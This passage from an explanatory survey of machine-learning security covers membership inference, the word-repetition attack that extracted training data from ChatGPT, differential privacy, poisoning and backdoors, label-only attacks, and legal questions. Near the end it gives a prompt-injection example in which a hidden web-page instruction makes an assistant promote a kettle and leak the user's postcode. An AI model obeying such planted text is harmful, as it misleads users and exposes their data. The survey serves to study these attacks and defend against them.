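### Membership tests that didn't need the model

Training hundreds of shadow copies of a large language model would be too expensive, so researchers have mostly used cheaper tests based on how well the model predicts a text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that most tests that don't set a separate threshold for each text can't reliably distinguish easy text the model has never seen from difficult text it was trained on.

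Many of the benchmarks for these tests were also flawed. If the members are news articles from before a model's training cut-off and the non-members are articles from after it, a program that looks for recent dates could separate them very well without querying the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can perform far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

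Their solution uses models whose developers released both the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They take a copy from partway through, which was trained only on the text used up to that point, and compare that text with the text used afterwards. Both parts come from the same distribution, so there should be no systematic difference in dates or subjects for a test to exploit.

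*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier benchmarks didn't rigorously check whether the supposed non-members were absent from the training data. For example, a dataset may leave out a web page but include a copy from another site. The researchers searched the full training data of OLMo 2, an open model, to remove such cases from their benchmark. The benchmark also covers the later stages of training, which earlier ones often neglected.

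These flaws cast doubt on many published success rates, but they don't show that language models are safe. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that attacks using reference models, which play much the same role as shadow models, can succeed on pre-trained language models, and that larger models weren't always more at risk.

### Ten thousand passages for $200

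If a model outputs a long exact copy of a text, that is better evidence that it was trained on the text than a statistical test would give, because a model is very unlikely to produce a page of somebody's text by chance. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had to check by hand whether each passage appeared on the web.

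In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the check. They combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text exactly. They had found no accidental match longer than 25 tokens in recent news articles.

ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, at first seemed to leak very little, because only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to memorised passages. But when the researchers asked it to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then began to produce other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied from its training data. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest of which had over 4,000 characters.

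The passages included poems, computer code and contact details. The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget might recover about a gigabyte of text, but this estimate assumes that ChatGPT would behave like a much smaller open model as the queries continued.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes an attack that gets ChatGPT to reveal training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. The researchers suspect that the repeated word affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in its training data, after which the model starts a new text. The attack worked only with single-token words, and some words were over 100 times more effective than others. It didn't work on the other production models they tested. They told OpenAI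 about it 90 days before publishing.

Chat training apparently hid the text that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorised without removing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of 1,000 passages it was known to have memorised, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related OpenAI model that wasn't designed for conversation completed 75%. Testing a chatbot with ordinary prompts can therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could extract.

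*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim passages from newer commercial models and, in some cases, entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the books were ones that an open model had already memorised heavily, so the results don't show how often extraction would work with an ordinary book.

### Differential privacy

The main formal defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes random choices. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

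P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This ε is a privacy parameter and is unrelated to the perturbation budget for images. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models for which the attacker's test would flag the record. The probability on the left is then the chance of a flag when the record is in the training data, and the one on the right is the chance when it isn't. So

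true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, a membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. This limit holds for any possible test. The likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate, against a model without differential privacy.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound at a 0.1% false-positive rate is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that guarantees this weak might still stop their attack in practice.

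The guarantee also covers only one record, and a person may have several in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues trained their face models on seven photographs of each person. If each photograph counts as a record, ε = 1 for one photograph becomes ε = 7 for the person, and the bound at a 0.1% false-positive rate again exceeds 100%. The developer can treat all of a person's photographs as a single record, but must then add more noise.

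#### What it costs in accuracy

The usual way to protect training records is to cap the length of each record's gradient during training and add random noise to the total. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A pattern shared by 1,000 records can move the total by up to 1,000, so the noise hardly matters, but a pattern found in only three records can move it by at most 3, so the noise mostly hides it. The model therefore loses accuracy mainly on rare cases, such as patients with an uncommon disease.

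Shokri and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop significantly when ε is small. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may need to memorise some records to be as accurate as possible. More training data helps, because a pattern that appears in three records out of 10,000 may appear in 300 out of a million.

### Cheaper defences

Developers can reduce overfitting by penalising large parameters during training, a form of regularisation. They can also return less information with each answer. Shokri and colleagues tried both on a model that sorted shoppers into 100 classes:

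| Defence | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% |
| Only the three highest scores | 66% | 92% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 66% | 89% |
| Only the label | 66% | 66% |
| Moderate penalty on large parameters | 72% | 77% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 63% | 53% |

A moderate penalty improved both accuracy and privacy, but the strongest penalty reduced a similar hospital model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. The attack figures are averages, so they don't measure how well the defences protect the most exposed people. Rounding worked better against face reconstruction. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed faces unrecognisable, though they didn't test an attack designed to overcome this defence.

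Language models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so developers often remove duplicates. Nasr and colleagues found that this made little difference for Pythia, a family of open models. From a billion tokens of output, they extracted 1.28 million different 50-token sequences from the 6.9-billion-parameter version trained on the original data, and 1.31 million from the version trained without duplicates. They attribute this to how coarsely the developers had removed duplicates. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that combining several prompts and versions of a model could double the risk of extraction, even after deduplication.

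A chatbot's developer can also compare each answer with the training data and block long matches. This takes a lot of storage. Nasr and colleagues' search index for nine terabytes of text took up 45 terabytes. A filter for exact matches also misses near-copies. The OpenAI model that completed 75% of the memorised passages exactly came within five words of the original on another 9%. A looser filter would catch those but block more legitimate quotations, such as standard software licences. Blocking can also reveal training data, because an attacker who knows about the filter can infer that a harmless paragraph was in the data if the chatbot stops halfway through it.

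## The three classes compared: goals, threat models and defences

A hospital that puts a diagnostic model online may face all three classes of attack, which differ in most of the ways that matter for defending the model.

| Class | What the attacker gains | Who is harmed | Access needed | Point of attack | Measure of success | Visible signs | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction manipulation | A wrong output that suits the attacker | People who rely on the output | Inputs, training data or pages the model reads | Training or use | Share of wrong answers under a stated limit | Wrong answers, if somebody checks them | Adversarial training for small changes; control of data sources for poisoning |
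| Model theft | A working copy or the parameters | The model's owner | Queries or the model file | Use or storage | The copy's accuracy, or its agreement with the original | Unusual patterns of queries or file access | Access control, plus monitoring across accounts |
| Data inference | Facts about the training data | People and organisations in the data | Queries, often with similar data | Use | True positives at a low false-positive rate, or records recovered | Often none | Differential privacy |

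Manipulation works only if the output changes and a person or another program relies on it. A card thief gains nothing from a low fraud score until the bank approves the purchase. The bank therefore has a second chance to stop the attack, for example by holding large payments for an hour. Model theft and data inference succeed as soon as the model's answers reach the attacker, even if every answer is correct.

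A bank can refund a payment and retrain a poisoned detector, but it can't take back parameters that a rival has stolen or make an employer forget that an applicant was in debt counselling. A stolen copy loses value as the original improves, whereas a fact about somebody's health may matter for life. Some wrong answers can also cause irreversible harm, such as one that sends a car through a stop sign.

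Wrong answers are also harder to notice than they may seem from the table. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Odyssey*, a report from the American research organisation MITRE, that malware detectors look for programs that behave abnormally, and that an attack on a system's decisions is much harder to recognise. A fraud detector that approves a stolen card runs exactly as it does when it approves a legitimate one. The bank needs outside evidence, such as a customer's complaint, to learn that the answer was wrong.

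Data inference may leave even less evidence. In the likelihood-ratio attack, the attacker does most of the computation on their own shadow models and may send the target only one ordinary query for each record. The model's owner also has less reason to look for attacks, because most of the harm is to other people.

### Adversarial training can expose the training data

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when a training image is changed slightly. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether this makes it easier to tell which images were used in training. They trained networks with and without the defence on three image datasets, then ran membership tests in which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

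The simpler test flags a picture as training data when the network's confidence in the right label is above a threshold. A newer test measures the network's confidence on an adversarial version of the picture instead. A robust network's confidence tends to stay high on altered training pictures but not on altered new ones, so the alteration often makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

| Pictures | Best membership test, ordinary network | Best membership test, adversarially trained network | Robust network's accuracy on altered training pictures | Its accuracy on altered new pictures |
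|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.85% | 68.83% | 99.00% | 77.63% |
| Clothing | 57.12% | 64.49% | 96.91% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 96.08% | 46.61% |

The last two columns suggest why the defence increases leakage. The network resists attacks less well on new pictures than on training pictures, so an attacker can use its resistance as a clue that a picture was in the training set. The size of that gap doesn't fully explain the leakage, since the faces leaked more than the clothing despite a smaller gap. Song and colleagues also argue that robust training increases each training picture's influence on the network. All six defences they tested, including three with provable guarantees, increased the risk.

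These figures are average accuracies, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. Song and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best result in each test, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse. The training sets were fairly small, from 1,900 to 60,000 images. Later robust networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images, which may make them depend less on individual real ones, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

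### Poison that makes other people's records leak

An attacker who can add training data can make someone else's record easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who add poisoned records once, before training, and can then only query the finished model.

The attacker needs poison that makes the model's output depend on whether the original target record was in the training data. Adding many copies of the record doesn't help, because the model would then give a confident prediction for it whether or not the original was there.

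A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a record by a vote among the most similar training records. Suppose it uses five votes, and an attacker wants to know whether a bank trained it on a particular customer's purchase, labelled "honest". The attacker adds four copies of the purchase to the training data, two labelled "honest" and two labelled "fraud", along with one slightly different purchase labelled "fraud".

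If the customer's record is in the data, it joins the four copies and the vote is 3 to 2 for "honest". If it isn't, the slightly different purchase takes the fifth place and the vote is 3 to 2 for "fraud". The attacker can therefore tell from one query whether the record is in the data, provided that no other training record is as close.

A single record rarely determines a neural network's answer so clearly, but the same principle still helps. Adding eight poisoned pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set (0.02% of the data) raised the true-positive rate for a chosen picture from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one in every hundred pictures tested were in the training set, about 41% of the pictures flagged as members would be correctly flagged without the poison, and 86% with it.

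Poisoning also helps attackers extract text. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit secret in the training text of a language model. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it, but only 230 after adding 64 poisoned sentences.

Poisoning had the largest effect on records that had been the safest. It makes the previous section's ordinary lorry as exposed as the strange one. An owner who measures leakage on clean data may therefore underestimate the risk to typical people. But Tramèr and colleagues let the attacker use any poison, however conspicuous, so a good data filter might catch some of it.

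Organisations that train a model together, such as two hospitals, can use encryption so that neither sees the other's records during training. But the encryption doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, and a dishonest hospital can choose what data it contributes. In the experiments, an attacker who supplied half the data cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight across all the other party's records.

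### Differential privacy in two other roles

Differential privacy still protects each record when the training set contains poisoned records, because the guarantee covers every possible training set. It also limits the effect of poisoning, because it restricts the influence of every record, including the poisoned ones.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection this gives. Let J measure how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants, with zero as complete success. If the attacker changes k records, and the training has privacy parameter ε with δ = 0, then

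J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

Each changed record can reduce J by at most a factor of e^ε, and the factors multiply. To divide J by τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, halving J takes at least 7 records and reducing it to a tenth at least 24. With ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3.

This is useful against someone who controls a few records, but not against the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models. For 250 records, the formula allows J to fall to about a hundred-billionth of its original value, even at ε = 0.1.

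Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how close an attacker could come to this limit. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning method, but not the random noise added during training. On a set of 317 artificial records with ε = 0.1, changing ten records had little effect, but the attacks worked better as more records were changed. On data about 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, changing 100 records was enough to push the model substantially towards rating a poor wine highly.

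All the attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. The formula may be too pessimistic for these learning methods, or a better attack may exist.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used the same definition against altered images. They treated one image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network and averages the scores over many runs, so that a small change to the pixels can move the average scores only a little. If A and B are the average scores of the leading class and the runner-up, no change within the chosen limit can alter the answer when

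A > e^(2ε) × B + (1 + e^ε) × δ

With the experiments' settings of ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, scores of 0.9 and 0.05 pass because the right-hand side is 0.56. Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 fail because the right-hand side is 1.66. The defender has to estimate A and B from a limited number of runs, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, a version of PixelDP built for changes of length 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 68.3%. This version certified correct answers for 59% of images against changes shorter than 0.09. A later noise method by Cohen and colleagues certified somewhat fewer images, but against changes more than five times as long.

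Lecuyer and colleagues stress that PixelDP is separate from the usual use of differential privacy in machine learning. PixelDP's noise protects a network's answer about a scan from changed pixels, while the usual noise, added during training, hides whose scans trained the network. Neither provides the other protection, so a hospital that wants both needs both kinds of noise, and each can reduce accuracy.

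### When defences help or hinder each other

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* that overfitting and memorisation may explain many of these side effects. A defence that makes the model depend more on individual records should increase the risk of data inference, and one that reduces this dependence should lower it. This fits Song and colleagues' results, as well as Shokri and colleagues' finding that a moderate penalty on large parameters improved both accuracy and privacy. Duddu and colleagues used the idea to predict two previously unexplored interactions, then confirmed them by experiment.

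*Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring such interactions, adds that model size, the amount of data and the distance of records from the decision boundary also matter. It says that no one has yet evaluated these factors comprehensively. It also notes that two defences can conflict when combined, making one less effective or the model less accurate.

Some defences work against two classes of attack. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data limits poisoning. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes PATE, a method that uses the same structure to protect privacy, since each person's record influences only one of the voting models. PATE also adds noise to the vote count to make the privacy guarantee formal.

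A developer can watermark a model by planting a secret trigger in it, then test a suspected copy for the same response. Papernot classifies this as poisoning by the defender, because the watermark works like a backdoor. Methods for removing an attacker's backdoor may therefore also help a thief remove the owner's watermark. Papernot thinks removing a backdoor or watermark is currently easier than planting one that lasts, which favours the defender against backdoors and the thief against watermarks.

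### Why hiding confidence scores only slows attackers

Confidence scores help all three kinds of attacker. An evader can see whether a change brought the input closer to a wrong answer, a thief can turn the score into an equation to solve for the model's parameters, and someone testing whether a record was in the training data can look for unusual confidence. Returning only labels makes all three attacks harder. With only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to copy models in 2016, and Shokri and colleagues' membership test was much less accurate.

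But labels still reveal where the answer changes. The toy fraud detector declines purchases above £400 abroad and above £800 at home. Somebody who sees only "approved" or "declined" can find each limit to the nearest pound in ten queries, by starting with a range of £0 to £1,000 and repeatedly halving it. Twenty labels are therefore enough to predict the detector's decisions with that precision, though three scores would have revealed its exact parameters.

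A card thief can use the same limits to evade the detector. For membership inference, an attacker can alter a record until its label changes, then use the size of the alteration in place of the missing score. Records the model was trained on tend to need larger alterations before their labels change.

Papernot makes a similar argument about refusing to answer when the model's confidence is low. Attackers will probably adapt to the cut-off, but finding it takes more work. Secrecy also fails completely if an insider leaks the model or somebody extracts it from a device. Still, the extra work may stop some attackers. For example, making twenty test purchases is easy on a public demonstration site but much harder for a thief whose card the bank blocks after three refusals.

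### How the law treats the three classes

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and confidentiality attacks. The article therefore names several kinds of manipulation but covers theft and data inference only under the broad term "confidentiality". It sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum ε for differential privacy.

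These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the toy bank's detector.

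*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argues that older US laws fit manipulation better than theft. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing or damaging computers without authorisation. Altering a model while somebody downloads it looks like a clear violation. Prosecutors could also argue that poisoned medical records, or an altered cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger amount, are code that causes damage. They might even extend this argument to stickers on a stop sign by treating the car as a computer.

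That argument is weaker for systems that are supposed to learn from the public, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because it is unclear when an ordinary message becomes an attack. Thomas Germain's false blog post about eating hot dogs would presumably be even harder to prosecute, since he published it on his own website. Some courts had treated a breach of a website's terms as unauthorised access, but the Supreme Court narrowed that part of the law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*.

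After Tramèr and colleagues published their extraction attacks in 2016, one of the affected companies replied that stealing a model would violate intellectual property law. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* disputes this. Copyright protects how a programmer wrote the code, not what the code does, and a model rebuilt from the original's answers is unlikely to share its code. Trade secret law might help an owner who took reasonable precautions. Terms of service bind customers who accept them, but may not help against a stranger who downloads a copy that a customer published.

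Copyright is also poorly suited to data inference. Facts can't be copyrighted in the United States, however much they cost to collect, so copyright probably wouldn't cover a recovered set of medical measurements. A recovered photograph or sound recording is more likely to be covered, but the claim belongs to the copyright owner, who may not be the patient. Privacy law, which the paper's legal scenarios don't examine, is a more natural basis for a patient's claim.

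It is also unclear who is liable when manipulation causes an accident. A drone maker might use a network from university researchers, convert it with open-source software and run it on another company's computers. If an adversarial example makes the drone crash, a court would have to decide which of them was careless. In 2018 there was no accepted standard of care for such attacks. Article 15 may help create one in Europe, though courts and regulators could disagree about what "appropriate" means.

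### What firms fear and what they have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. When asked openly about their security worries, respondents mentioned ordinary problems such as access control more often than attacks on models. Of the specific attacks, they named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model theft once. The researchers then described each attack and asked why it was or wasn't relevant:

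| Attack | Most common specific reason for concern | Most common reason for not worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in their application (10 replies) | Outsiders can't reach the training data (14) |
| Evasion | It would harm the model's performance (11) | Attackers can't reach the inputs (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It doesn't matter in their application (10) |
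| Model theft | They would lose intellectual property (8) | It doesn't matter in their application (13) |

A hospital that collects its own records may be justified in trusting its training data. A firm that downloads images from the web has less reason to, because Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned such collections by buying expired domains.

Twenty-four respondents said that someone had got round one of their AI systems, but only five of the descriptions clearly matched an attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two poisoning. In one case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their results. In another, employees of a partner company who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. Two of the evasion cases were image errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had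 caused them on purpose.

No respondent clearly described a case of model theft or membership inference. This is weak evidence that such attacks were rare, because both can leave all the model's answers correct, so the owner may never find out. The respondents were also volunteers, many from online groups for practitioners, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole.

Since then, Microsoft has found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, and in 2026 Anthropic alleged copying on a far larger scale than anything in the survey. The best-documented cases of data inference, including the extraction of text from ChatGPT, are still researchers' demonstrations, though attackers who do the same thing privately have little reason to disclose it.

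### Attacks that cross the boundaries

Attacks are harder to classify by aim when an attacker has several aims or needs one kind of attack to carry out another. In *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government*, Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020) give the example of a broker who queries a public agency's loan model until they learn its risk limits. The broker can use these limits to offer lower rates, which makes this model theft for profit. An applicant who learned the same limits could adjust an application to fall within them, which would make the theft preparation for evasion.

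Techniques from one class can also serve the goals of another. Song and colleagues used adversarial examples to find out who was in the training data, and Tramèr and colleagues used poisoning for the same purpose. Neither attack depends on anyone believing a wrong answer. A hospital that assigned adversarial examples to its security team and membership inference to its privacy team could easily miss both attacks.

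A single hidden instruction can also do two kinds of harm. Suppose a kettle maker's web page contains a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to recommend the kettle and to load a picture from a web address that ends with the user's postcode. The biased recommendation is prediction manipulation. Loading the picture sends the postcode to the company that runs the server, and this leak falls outside the three classes, like the forwarded private messages described at the start.

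Each half of this attack needs its own defence. Comparing the recommendation with independent reviews might expose the bias but wouldn't stop the request that carries the postcode. Blocking requests to unknown addresses would protect the postcode, but the assistant would still recommend the kettle.
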